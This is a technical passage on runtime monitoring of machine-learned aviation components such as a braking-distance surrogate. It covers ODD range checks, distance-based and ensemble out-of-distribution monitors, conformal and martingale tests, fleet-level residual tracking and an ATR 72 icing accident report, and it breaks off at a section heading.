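DLR runs these rules in RTLola, a data-stream monitoring language developed by CISPA, a German research centre for information security. An RTLola specification names the incoming data streams and defines triggers, the conditions that count as violations. Engineers can run the same specification on recorded logs or on board the aircraft.

Writing triggers by hand for a long ODD is slow and error-prone. Torens, Gupta and colleagues automated most of the work in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. An engineer enters the ODD in a graphical tool, which exports a structured text file with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The engineer can add warning limits inside these, such as 25 and 45 metres for a permitted height of 20 to 50 metres. A script then turns every limit into a trigger.

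Engineers still have to match each ODD parameter to a recorded signal by hand, which can introduce errors. The ODD gives height in metres above the ground, while the drone's log gives it in millimetres above sea level. In the published example, the height limits become 200 and 230 metres above sea level, which implies ground at 180 metres. If those limits were reused at a sea-level airfield, the monitor would reject a drone flying at 30 metres and accept one at 210. For the flight tests, DLR avoided this by subtracting the mapped terrain height from the measured altitude. A monitor for the braking surrogate would need similar care, because a reversed wind sign could corrupt its input as easily as the network's.

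Torens and colleagues checked the generated triggers on logs from the drone flights and on a simulated Boeing 737-200. In the simulator, they changed the autopilot's targets to push the aircraft outside its limits. These tests covered height, speed, pitch and roll, which are easy to measure. The researchers acknowledge that no sensor directly measures conditions such as cloudiness, and conclude that a learned component cannot be used safely if nothing can determine whether it is inside its ODD.

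The braking surrogate has this problem with the runway surface state, which the crew enter. Software can confirm that the entry is one of the six listed states, but not that it is correct.

Dario and colleagues tested monitors for a network that finds runways in camera images. The network's operational design domain (ODD) requires clear daylight and an unobstructed runway, but their data recorded no weather, so their ODD monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude. To test their other monitors, they added fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to 2,212 images without changing the position data. The ODD monitor cannot detect any of these changes.

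### Distance from the training data

When no sensor measures a condition, a monitor can look for its effects on the input. DLR's second monitor calculates four properties of each image:

- brightness;
- saturation, the strength of the colours;
- entropy, which is low when an image has little contrast;
- the share of pixels that lie on an edge.

For each property, engineers fit a curve to the values in the training images and reject new images whose values fall in the extreme tails, where the network had little or no training data. Dario and colleagues use the same method and give 1% as an example cutoff. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of valid images, together they may reject up to 4%.

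For the last DLR flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a camera fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a monitor without the edge measure would have missed the blur. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the taped images from the untaped ones. The test covered only one strong blur on one flight.

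A check can also miss a bad input if it runs after the image has been processed. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report from EASA and Daedalean, points out that software can brighten a dark image to a standard level without restoring the missing detail. A brightness check after that step would pass the image.

Separate checks on each property miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance, which DLR also uses, takes account of how values vary together:

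*D*(*x*) = √( (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ) ).

Here *x* is the list of input values, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how strongly the values are related. With a single input, *D* is how many standard deviations that input is from its average.

Suppose an airline's recorded landings average 55 tonnes and 128 knots, with standard deviations of 5 tonnes and 6 knots and a correlation of 0.95. A 65-tonne aircraft landing at 140 knots is two standard deviations above average in both weight and speed, and its Mahalanobis distance is 2.0. The jammed-flap landing, at 45 tonnes and 140 knots, is two standard deviations below average in weight and two above in speed. Its distance is 12.6 because light aircraft rarely land fast. If the data followed a normal distribution, only 1% of ordinary landings would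 exceed a distance of about 3.0, so a threshold there would easily flag the jammed-flap landing.

The formula describes the data as a single ellipse, which can be badly wrong. If half of the airline's contaminated-runway records are cold snow landings and half are warmer rain landings, their average temperature is about 2.5 °C. The dangerous landing at 0 °C is then only about 0.2 standard deviations from the average, even though the airline has no records near it.

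A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest training example:

*d*(*x*) = minᵢ √ Σₖ ( (*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ) / *s*ₖ )²,

where *i* runs over the examples, *k* runs over the inputs and *s*ₖ sets the scale for each input. To choose a threshold, engineers can hold back some valid landings, calculate their distances and take the value that 99% of them fall below. The landing at 0 °C, five degrees from any record, would exceed it if the held-back landings all had much closer neighbours.

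This monitor needs the training data, or a reduced version of it, stored on the aircraft. A set of 544,000 examples with six inputs each takes up about 13 megabytes, nearly 200 times the size of the 70-kilobyte network that Gauffriau and colleagues trained. The scales are also a matter of judgement. The formula treats a two-degree difference the same at every temperature, although it matters much more near freezing than at 20 °C.

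### Reconstruction error

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and distances between lists that long mean little. Cima and colleagues discuss compressing the image first. One way is an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder reduces the input to a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list. Engineers train both halves to make the difference small on the training data, then use that difference as the monitor's score:

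*r*(*x*) = ‖ *x* − decoder(encoder(*x*)) ‖.

The same method could be applied to landings with a simple autoencoder that compresses mass and speed into one number. Little information would be lost because the two normally rise together. For the jammed-flap landing, the autoencoder would return roughly 55 tonnes and 128 knots, which is 10 tonnes and 12 knots away from the actual values. Engineers can set the alarm threshold from the errors on held-back landings, as they can for the nearest-neighbour distance.

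But an autoencoder can also accurately rebuild inputs that it should reject. An 85-tonne aircraft landing at 160 knots follows the same relation between mass and speed as the training data, so the reconstruction error could be small even though both values lie far beyond that data. A range check would catch this landing. In images, a small object such as a vehicle on a distant runway changes few pixels and adds little to the total error.

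Cima and colleagues explain that if the compressed inputs have the wrong distribution, so do the original inputs, but the compressed inputs can have the right distribution even when the originals do not. They also describe an automated taxiing system whose developers used an autoencoder as one of several monitors but did not trust it to enforce safety.

### Model uncertainty and internal values

The monitors described so far need only the input, but others use the learned component itself. To build an ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree where the training data constrain them and to differ elsewhere, so a wide spread in their outputs can serve as a warning.

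In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues from Ghent University and Boeing tried this on a surrogate that, like the braking network, takes numerical inputs. The surrogate imitates a simulation of the system that feeds nitrogen-enriched air into fuel tanks to reduce the risk of explosion. Certification requires analyzing more than 10,000 simulated flights, and the researchers wanted to speed this up. Their data contained 12,000 simulated flights, each with 15 inputs and 19 temperatures and oxygen levels to predict over time.

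One study tested how an ensemble responds to unfamiliar inputs by training it on all flights except maintenance flights, which begin with unusual oxygen levels. The spread of the ensemble's outputs correlated strongly with whether a flight was one of those left out. This is encouraging for surrogates with numerical inputs, but the study gives no alarm threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate, so engineers could not base a safety argument on it.

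The researchers also compared the ensemble with two methods that need less computation. They checked how often the true value fell within each method's interval, which for the ensemble was the average prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The ensemble gave the most reliable intervals, but they were occasionally too narrow, and it needed about 23 networks before the results levelled off. Quantile regression, which trains networks to predict an upper and a lower limit directly, gave wider intervals. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and repeats the prediction, gave inconsistent results.

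Agreement within an ensemble can also be misleading. If every copy of the braking network uses softsign units, every copy's output levels off at very high speeds, and they may all predict similar distances that are too short.

Other monitors check values inside the network. Dario and colleagues record the values of the network's last internal layer for every correct runway detection in the training images, group similar sets of values, and draw a box around each group. In service, the monitor rejects a detection if its values fall outside every box. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific test that rejects a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the features that the prediction normally depends on. This test targets images that look valid and produce a confident answer for the wrong reasons.

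Any of these monitors can raise an alarm either because the input is unfamiliar or because the network is mishandling a familiar one. Dario and colleagues therefore reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for monitors that examine only the input.

### Safety envelopes for stall detection

In *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models* (Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues), researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute combined a distance check with a confidence check and proved mathematically that their definitions behave as intended. They applied the checks to stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing's angle of attack, its angle to the oncoming air, is too steep. The data came from vibration sensors in the skin of a small wing, tested in a wind tunnel at a grid of 266 combinations of airspeed and angle of attack.

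For each combination θ, the researchers described the energy of the vibration signal over one second by a normal distribution with mean μ_θ and standard deviation σ_θ. A new reading *x* has to pass two tests. It is z-predictable if at least one known combination could plausibly have produced it:

μ_θ − *z*σ_θ < *x* < μ_θ + *z*σ_θ for some θ.

With several sensors, the test becomes a Mahalanobis distance below *z*. The reading is τ-confident if the probability of stall, or of no stall, is at least τ. The monitor calculates this from the density *p*_θ(*x*), which measures how likely each combination is to produce the reading:

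Probability(stall | *x*) = Σ *p*_θ(*x*) over stalled combinations / Σ *p*_θ(*x*) over all combinations.

The safety envelope contains the readings that pass both tests. For readings outside the envelope, the monitor does not report whether there is a stall. An earlier paper, *Towards Provably Correct Probabilistic Flight Systems* (Cruz-Camacho, Paul and colleagues), suggests values of *z* between 2 and 6 and a τ of about 95% or more.

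| Airspeed | Sensors | Readings inside the envelope | Readings inside but misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres per second | 1 | 99.5% | 0.13% |
| 20 metres per second | 1 | 93.8% | 0.88% |
| Unknown | 1 | 73.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 metres per second | 2 | 91.8% | 0.05% |
| Unknown | 2 | 80.0% | 0.99% |

The meaning of a reading depends on airspeed. A signal energy of 1 probably indicates a stall at 6 metres per second but normal flight at 20. A second sensor recovers some of the missing information, although part of the improvement at 20 metres per second comes from a stricter τ.

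The researchers wrote their definitions and proofs in Agda, a language in which a computer checks every step, and generated a working z-predictability monitor from them. The proofs establish that the definitions match the mathematics, but not that a real wing's signals follow the normal distributions. The error rates in the table also come from those distributions rather than from new flights.

The τ test also assumes an input distribution in which every combination of airspeed and angle is equally likely. Suppose half of the combinations are stalled, and a reading is nine times as likely in a stall as in normal flight. The formula then gives a 90% probability of stall. If the wing is stalled for only one reading in 1,000, the correct probability is about 0.9%. The researchers list better estimates of how often each state occurs as future work.

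### A monitor calibrated on simulated flights

None of the thresholds so far comes with a limit on how many violations the monitor will miss. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) provides such a limit for a monitor that warns test pilots, who fly aircraft whose handling is not yet fully understood. In its example, the pilot applies the rudder for one second in each direction. The flight counts as unsafe if sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that.

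The researchers simulated the manoeuvre repeatedly, each time drawing the aircraft's properties at random from a known range, until they had 50 unsafe flights. In flight, the monitor takes the last three measurements, which are 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear formula to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second later. It then compares the predicted state *y* with the simulated ones:

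*s*(*y*) = (distance to nearest unsafe state)² − (distance to nearest safe state)².

A low score indicates danger. To set the threshold, the researchers score each of the 50 unsafe flights against the other flights and sort the scores from lowest to highest, as in ordinary conformal prediction. For a tolerated miss rate ε of 10%, the threshold is the 46th score, and the monitor warns whenever a new score is at or below it. With this threshold, at most 10% of flights that become unsafe will lack a timely warning.

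The number of unsafe simulations limits how small the miss rate ε can be. With 50 unsafe simulations, the smallest possible ε is 1/51, or about 2%. A miss rate of one in 1,000 would require 999.

The researchers repeated the calibration ten times and tested the monitor on 500 simulated flights. The miss rate stayed below the limit, and the monitor gave fewer false alarms than three of the four alternatives. The fourth used a simpler score, the size of the predicted sideways acceleration, with a threshold calibrated in the same way. When engineers know which quantity has to stay within a limit, a score based on that quantity therefore seems the better choice, and nearest neighbours are more useful for dangers that are hard to define.

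The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft's properties come from the distribution that the researchers simulated, but the purpose of a test flight is to find out what those properties are. If the unsafe flights of real aircraft differ from the simulated ones by a total variation distance of 0.1, the limit on missed warnings rises from 10% to 20%. The monitor is meant to protect pilots from unexpected behaviour, but its guarantee weakens as the aircraft differs more from the simulations. The monitor predicts a quarter of a second ahead, which is about as long as a person takes to react to a simple signal, so a working system would probably need to predict further ahead.

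### Why most alarms may be false

A limit on missed violations does not limit false alarms, and these dominate when violations are rare. Suppose one landing in 10,000 violates an assumption of the braking surrogate. A monitor catches 99% of violations and gives a false alarm on 1% of valid landings. In a million landings, there are 100 violations, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 landings. The share of alarms that are real is

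99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%,

or about one in 100. An airline with 1,000 landings a day would have about ten alarms a day, with a real one roughly every ten days. Crews would soon learn to distrust it.

The table below shows the share of alarms that are real for other rates, again for a monitor that catches 99% of violations.

| Landings with a violation | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
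|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

At one violation in 10,000, improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real violations. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.01% raises that share to about half. Engineers can reduce false alarms by loosening the threshold, but the monitor then misses more violations. A range rule with accurate sensors largely avoids this trade-off, because a landing with a 9-knot tailwind does not break a 10-knot limit. Statistical monitors cannot avoid it, because a threshold at the 99th percentile of valid landings rejects 1% of them by design.

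The rates also have to be stated per landing. If a monitor checks ten times during an approach, with a 1% false-alarm rate per check and independent errors, it will raise a false alarm on nearly 10% of valid landings.

To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than 0.01% of valid landings, engineers need about 30,000 valid landings without an alarm, which the airline would record in a month. To show with the same confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of violations, they need about 300 violations, all detected. If violations occur on one in 10,000 landings, the airline would take more than eight years to record that many. Engineers therefore have to create violations, as DLR did with tape, and the measured detection rate applies only to the kinds they thought to create.

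### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a monitor that detected every unfamiliar input without a false alarm would miss some errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that unfamiliar inputs are not the same as inputs that produce wrong outputs, and that a safety monitor should be judged by how well it rejects wrong outputs. A network can give the right answer for an input unlike its training data, and an alarm then only makes the system less available. It can also give a wrong answer for a familiar input, which an out-of-distribution monitor will let through.

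The researchers tested this with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. Because they knew which test images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution monitor. In 18 experiments, the unfamiliar images showed objects from categories the network had never learned, so every answer it gave for them was wrong. Even in this case, which should be the easiest for such a monitor, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these experiments. The missed errors were all on familiar images. The results were worse when the researchers blurred or brightened the images, or altered them to deceive the network.

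Guérin and colleagues also object that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. As they brightened a set of images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the data determines at which step the images become unfamiliar. Errors, by contrast, are easy to define when the right answer is available. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitor thresholds, also judges monitors by errors, counting a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, however familiar the input.

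Monitors for flight-performance models can also accept inputs with larger errors than the ones they reject. In the fuel-flow study, a monitor that rejected aircraft types far from their nearest neighbour would have accepted the ATR 42-400 and rejected the Fokker 100, although the error for the ATR was more than twice as large. The Airbus guarantee for the braking surrogate allows up to 400 underestimates in a million ordinary landings. A monitor that rejects 1% of ordinary landings for reasons unrelated to these errors would catch about four of the 400.

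The reply to Guérin and colleagues is that the true answer is often unavailable in service when the crew need it. For example, the aircraft carries a surrogate because it cannot run the reference model, and nobody can measure the stopping distance until the aircraft has stopped. Dario and colleagues accept the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs, but call the set of inputs that a network handles correctly purely theoretical, since finding it would require the right answer for every possible input. A monitor in flight must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as distance from the training data, ensemble spread or the network's internal values.

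The two positions are compatible, because Guérin and colleagues are mainly concerned with how engineers evaluate monitors before service, when the right answers are available. For the braking surrogate, engineers can run the reference model on any input, including inputs outside the ODD, and count how many underestimates and how many good predictions the monitor rejects. They can also use the right answers to build a better monitor. Guérin and colleagues fitted a box monitor only to training images that the network had classified correctly, which raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

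There is still reason to reject unfamiliar inputs, even though their outputs might be right. The Airbus guarantee covers only inputs from the stated distribution, and the FAA treats any output for an input outside the ODD as unintended behaviour. The data included no landings on slush, so the engineers have no evidence about whether the output for such a landing would be right.

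## Comparing predictions with measured performance over many flights

A monitor that checks a single landing has to accept or reject it before anyone knows how far the aircraft will roll. The flight recorder then records the actual stopping distance, and within weeks an airline has thousands of landings to compare with the predictions. These records can reveal violations of the input-distribution assumptions that can't be detected from any single input.

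One example is an airline's move to wetter airports, which changes only the mix of landings. Another is slow brake wear, for which the network has no input. Technicians may also recalibrate an airspeed sensor incorrectly, so that it reads 2 knots low. A reading of 138 knots is unremarkable, but an aircraft flying at 140 has about 3% more energy to lose than that reading implies.

Engineers can look for such changes in the recorded inputs or in the outcomes. To check outcomes for the braking surrogate, they can rerun the reference model on the ground and see whether the surrogate still overestimates the reference model's distance. They can also compare the surrogate's prediction with the measured distance, which tests the reference model as well.

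| Change | Recorded inputs | Surrogate against rerun reference model | Prediction against measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wet runways | The mix changes clearly | More underestimates, if the surrogate is weaker on wet runways | Changes if either model is less accurate on wet runways |
| Worn brakes | No change | No change | Landings are longer than before for the same prediction |
| Speed sensor reads 2 knots low | Speeds fall slightly for a given mass | Little or no change, because both models receive the same wrong speed | Landings are longer than before for the same prediction |

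### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of data and compares it with the difference that chance alone would produce. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. Engineers choose a similarity score *k* that is close to 1 for two nearly identical landings and close to 0 for very different ones. For calibration landings *a* and service landings *b*, they calculate

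average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*).

If both sets come from the same distribution, landings resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the score is close to zero. To see how large a score chance can produce, engineers pool the landings, split them at random many times, and recalculate the score for each split. A score above 95% of those from the random splits counts as a change at the 5% level. Because the score compares all of a landing's parameters together, the test can detect storms that bring wet runways and tailwinds at the same time, which tests on single parameters miss.

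The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test on one batch. An airline that tests a fresh batch every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed a similar problem with accumulating data. They simulated a yes-or-no event with a true rate of 60% and calculated a lower limit on the rate that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The limit met that target when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as observations arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs. Dividing the 10% among all the tests restores the guarantee but makes real changes harder to detect.

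### Martingales and the recency test

Sequential tests avoid this problem by treating the evidence as a gambler's money. If every bet is fair, the money is a martingale, meaning that the expected amount after the next bet equals the present amount, whatever happened before. By Doob's inequality, a gambler who makes such bets, starts with 1 unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in *C* chance of ever reaching *C* units. Engineers can therefore set up bets that are fair only if the input distribution has not changed, and raise an alarm at 100 units. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1% over the whole period, however often they check.

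Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built such a test for images. They train a small neural network on pairs of examples, one older and one newer, to pick out the newer one. In service, they pair each new example with a randomly chosen original that they had held back from training. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, so it is right half the time. After *n* pairs with *S* right answers, the score is

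*M* = e^*S* / ((1 + e) / 2)^*n*.

Each right answer multiplies the score by about 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These factors average 1, which makes the bet fair. The quickest possible alarm takes 13 right answers in a row. After each pair, the researchers add the new example to the training data and update the network, so it can learn to recognise a change that was not in its earlier training data.

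The method was tested in a flight simulator, on an aircraft that uses an outside camera to taxi along the runway centreline. The test used one random image from each taxi run, because images from the same run are too alike to count as separate evidence. The original images came from mornings and afternoons, and the new ones from the evening, in time order. The alarm came in all 100 trials, after 14.5 runs on average. An earlier martingale method, which bets on how far each image is from its nearest neighbour, took 161 runs on average and missed the change in 34 trials. Using features from a pretrained network instead of raw images reduced these figures to 37 runs and one missed change.

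The recency test also detected a camera knocked out of alignment in all 100 trials, after about 22 runs on average. In 300 trials without a change, it gave two false alarms, or 0.67%. In a laboratory test, a floating robot repeatedly approached a docking target that the researchers covered with one more white strip each time. The recency test raised an alarm on the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed on the 30th.

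These changes were large, and both changes to the taxi images could make the aircraft run off the runway. With the published formula, the score tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so a subtler change may never trigger an alarm. Smaller stakes solve this, but detection takes longer. If the network is right 60% of the time, replacing e with e^0.4 in the formula gives an alarm after about 230 landings.

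Luo and colleagues designed the test to detect gradual changes across many flights, not a sudden event within one. Monitoring a fleet can reveal these changes sooner because every aircraft contributes examples. But an alarm can be correct and still be useless to an airline. If the original data cover a whole year and monitoring starts in November, the network can soon distinguish the new landings by their wintry conditions, even though the original data included winter. Engineers would do better to compare each month with the same month in the original data.

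### Tracking the underestimation rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on errors, since many shifts do no harm. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier on images they had blurred, moved sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. Only moving the digit consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of 10 percentage points, although it looks like the least serious change to a person.

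Their method calculates an upper limit *U* on the error rate before service and a lower limit *L* on the average error rate in service, which it updates as outcomes arrive. It raises an alarm when

*L* > *U* + tolerance.

The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so continuous checking does not increase the chance of a false alarm. Outcomes can arrive late or in batches, so the method suits an airline that downloads its recordings once a day. For the braking surrogate, the Airbus figure of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is already an upper limit and could serve as *U*. Rerunning the reference model would supply the outcomes.

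Luo and colleagues object that a monitor based on outcomes may give its warning only after performance has fallen. A loosening bolt does its job until it drops out. The objection carries weight for the braking surrogate because underestimates are so rare. If they occur at a rate ε, the number of independent landings needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3 / ε.

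| Underestimation rate | Landings for a 95% chance of one case | Airline with 1,000 landings a day | One aircraft with five landings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 days | 1.6 years |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴, the guaranteed limit | 7,500 | 7.5 days | 4 years |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵, the limit of the test-set estimate | 300,000 | 10 months | 164 years |

Ducoffe reports the two lower rates for the corrected surrogate. The guarantee allows three underestimates in 7,500 landings, so one would not violate it. To show that the rate has risen, engineers need to see more underestimates than would be plausible if the guarantee held.

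A martingale is another way to do this counting. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2.5 for each underestimate and by 0.9994 for every other landing. If the true rate of underestimates is 4 × 10⁻⁴ or lower, the expected score never grows, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 and raises an alarm is at most 1%. If the rate is 1 × 10⁻³, the score typically reaches 100 after about 15,000 landings, which would take a large airline two weeks and a single aircraft about eight years.

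A test that averages over a system's whole time in service reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the rate is 4 × 10⁻⁴ for 100,000 landings and then rises to 2 × 10⁻³. The running average takes another 60,000 landings to pass 1 × 10⁻³. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every landing and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ landings, or 100 landings when δ is 1%. An airline with 1,000 landings a day that wants at most one false alarm a year needs a δ of about 1 in 365,000. Detecting a rate of 1 × 10⁻³ then takes roughly 40,000 landings instead of 15,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related scheme to harmful shifts and finds that the delay shrinks as the rise in expected error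 grows.

### Using the size of the difference

A count of underestimates discards most of the information in each landing. An aircraft that stops 5 metres short of the predicted distance counts the same as one that stops 300 metres short, although the prediction was nearly an underestimate in the first case. Engineers can keep this information by recording the residual for each landing, which here is the measured distance minus the predicted distance.

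Suppose that an aircraft's landings are on average 200 metres shorter than predicted, with a standard deviation of 60 metres. If the residuals (measured minus predicted distance) follow a normal distribution, about 4 landings in 10,000 are longer than predicted. If brake wear then adds 30 metres to every landing, that rate rises about fivefold, to 2.3 in 1,000. With a 1% chance of a false alarm and about an 80% chance of detection, a test on the average residual needs about 40 landings to detect the wear, while a test that counts landings longer than predicted needs about 3,000.

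The simplest residual chart plots every landing with limits three standard deviations either side of the average, here 180 metres. It suits a sudden fault, such as the loss of a brake, but usually takes many landings to reveal a drift of 30 metres. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small differences:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − *r*₀ − 15),

where *r*ₜ is the latest residual and *r*₀ is the usual average, both in metres. While the brakes are sound, the 15-metre deduction pulls the total back towards zero. After the change, the total grows by about 15 metres per landing. An alarm threshold of 600 metres gives a warning after about 40 landings, with a false alarm roughly every 2,000. For an aircraft that lands five times a day, that means a warning in eight days and about one false alarm a year.

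Averages can hide rare but dangerous errors, however. If the surrogate underestimates the distance by 400 metres on slush, and slush accounts for one landing in 1,000, the average residual changes by only 0.4 metres. Engineers therefore need a separate chart for each runway state. They must also count underestimates, because a state with ten landings a year provides too little data for a chart.

### When pilots brake gently

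The measured distance also depends on how hard the crew brake. An aircraft that starts braking at 140 knots and slows at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 1,300 metres. If the prediction assumes this deceleration but the crew have a long runway and slow at only 1.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft stops in about 1,730 metres. The prediction is then 430 metres too short, although the model may be accurate for the assumed braking.

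Gentle braking can also hide a problem. If worn brakes and a slippery surface limit the aircraft to 1.6 metres per second squared, a crew who use 1.5 still stop in 1,730 metres, the same distance as with good brakes. Only a crew who need full braking will discover that the shortest possible distance has grown from 1,300 to 1,620 metres. Automatic brakes add to this effect because they adjust brake pressure to hold a chosen deceleration.

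Engineers can remove the false underestimates by recalculating each prediction for the deceleration the crew actually used. They need other evidence to find the hidden loss of braking force. Worn brakes may need more pressure for the same deceleration, and activity in the anti-skid system, which releases the brakes when a wheel starts to slip, shows that the tyres had reached the limit of their grip. Landings at that limit are the most informative, but they are rare and occur mostly on short or slippery runways.

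A recent method appears to suit this shortage. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true outcomes with many estimated ones. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

estimated rate over all cases + (true rate − estimated rate) over the cases with known outcomes.

For example, rerunning an accurate model might show underestimates on 0.05% of all landings. Among 2,000 landings with full braking, the reruns might show underestimates on 0.10% and the measurements on 0.30%. The combined estimate is 0.05% + (0.30% − 0.10%) = 0.25%. When the estimated outcomes are accurate, this method gives tighter limits and earlier alarms than using the true outcomes alone. The limit on false alarms holds even when the estimates are inaccurate.

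But the method assumes that the cases with known outcomes come from the same distribution as the rest. Full-braking landings do not, so the correction of 0.20 percentage points may be far too large for an ordinary dry runway. An airline could meet the assumption by choosing landings at random and asking crews to brake fully on them, but that would wear the brakes and alarm the passengers. Applying the correction separately to each runway state would reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

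### Aircraft that already compare expected and actual performance

The ATR 72, a turboprop airliner, carries a system that makes this kind of comparison in flight. Its Aircraft Performance Monitoring (APM) calculates the drag the aircraft should have and compares it with the drag it actually has, because ice on the wings adds drag. The final report on a 2024 ATR 72 crash by CENIPA, Brazil's aeronautical accident investigation centre, describes three levels of alert:

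| Alert | Condition in cruise |
|---|---|
| Cruise speed low | Drag about 10% above the expected value, and speed at least 10 knots below it |
| Degraded performance | Drag about 22% or 28% above the expected value, and speed 15 to 20 knots below it |
| Increase speed | Degraded performance, and speed less than 10 knots above the minimum manoeuvring speed for icing |

APM detects the loss of performance whatever the ice looks like, but its alerts do not measure how severe the icing is. It also assumes that the crew have set the correct take-off weight on a rotary selector. The system subtracts the fuel burned from this weight, so a wrong entry would give the wrong expected drag. The alerts work only if there is some sign of icing, such as an earlier detection of ice or an outside temperature below 10 °C. *Prevent Loss Of Control In Flight*, a presentation for operators by Viala, Cizabuiroz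 and Jouas, lists an always-available APM among ATR's safety improvements.

Such a threshold has to lie above the normal differences between healthy aircraft. Deiler and Fezans (2020) used data from 75,689 airliner flights to estimate the largest performance variation within a fleet, and found that they could clearly distinguish the expected effect of icing from that variation. This result is encouraging for detecting sudden, large losses. Slow brake wear is harder to detect because it may stay within the fleet's normal variation for months, so engineers need to compare each aircraft with its own history.

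Take-off performance monitoring compares actual acceleration with the expected value while the aircraft is still on the runway. If the crew enter 60 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 70, it will accelerate about 14% less than expected at the same thrust. A dragging brake or an engine producing too little thrust also reduces acceleration, so the comparison can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Airlines also compare fuel use in cruise with the manufacturer's figures to track wear on each aircraft.

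### Recording what happened

The ATR 72 in the CENIPA report made three flights on 9 August 2024. On the first, APM gave the cruise speed alert and the airframe de-icing system failed. On the second, all three APM alerts came on, and the speed fell to 161 knots, below the 167-knot minimum for the selected weight. The crew descended and the aircraft recovered. Nobody entered these events in the technical logbook after either flight, and the investigators found no record that the second flight's crew had told the airline's operations centre. On the third flight, the aircraft stalled in severe icing and crashed, killing all 62 people on board.

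The investigators concluded that the habit of leaving faults out of the logbook contributed to the aircraft entering icing conditions with its de-icing system inoperative. The airline's maintenance programme scheduled a download of recorded flight data at each daily check, but even prompt analysis of a daily download can come too late for an aircraft that flies three times a day. Maintenance staff need to know about a large loss of performance before the next departure, although they can leave a drift of a few metres until the download.

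EASA expects this planning for learned components to begin before approval. Its Concept Paper asks applicants to identify the data the system must record for continuous safety assessment. They must also define the metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. EASA also treats recording as part of explainability, so that investigators can reconstruct what the component did.

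Airlines can build on flight data monitoring, which ATR (2016) defines as a proactive, non-punitive programme for gathering and analysing data from routine flights. An existing programme may not record all the data needed to check a learned component. For the braking surrogate, the record should include the inputs exactly as the network received them, because a reversed wind sign would not show in the original sensor data. It should also include the predicted distance, the software version and any monitor alarms. To interpret the measured distance, engineers need the points where braking began and ended, the deceleration, the brake pressures and the anti-skid activity.

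## Combining monitors and switching to a fallback

Flight recordings can protect later flights, but a crew who get an alarm during an approach still have to land. At a ground speed of 130 knots, an aircraft five nautical miles from the runway reaches it in a little over two minutes. In that time, the system has to combine the results of several monitors and choose a response. It can keep using the surrogate's distance, add a margin to it, withdraw it and alert the crew, or switch to a fallback, a simpler and more trusted way of finding the distance.

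### Combining alarms

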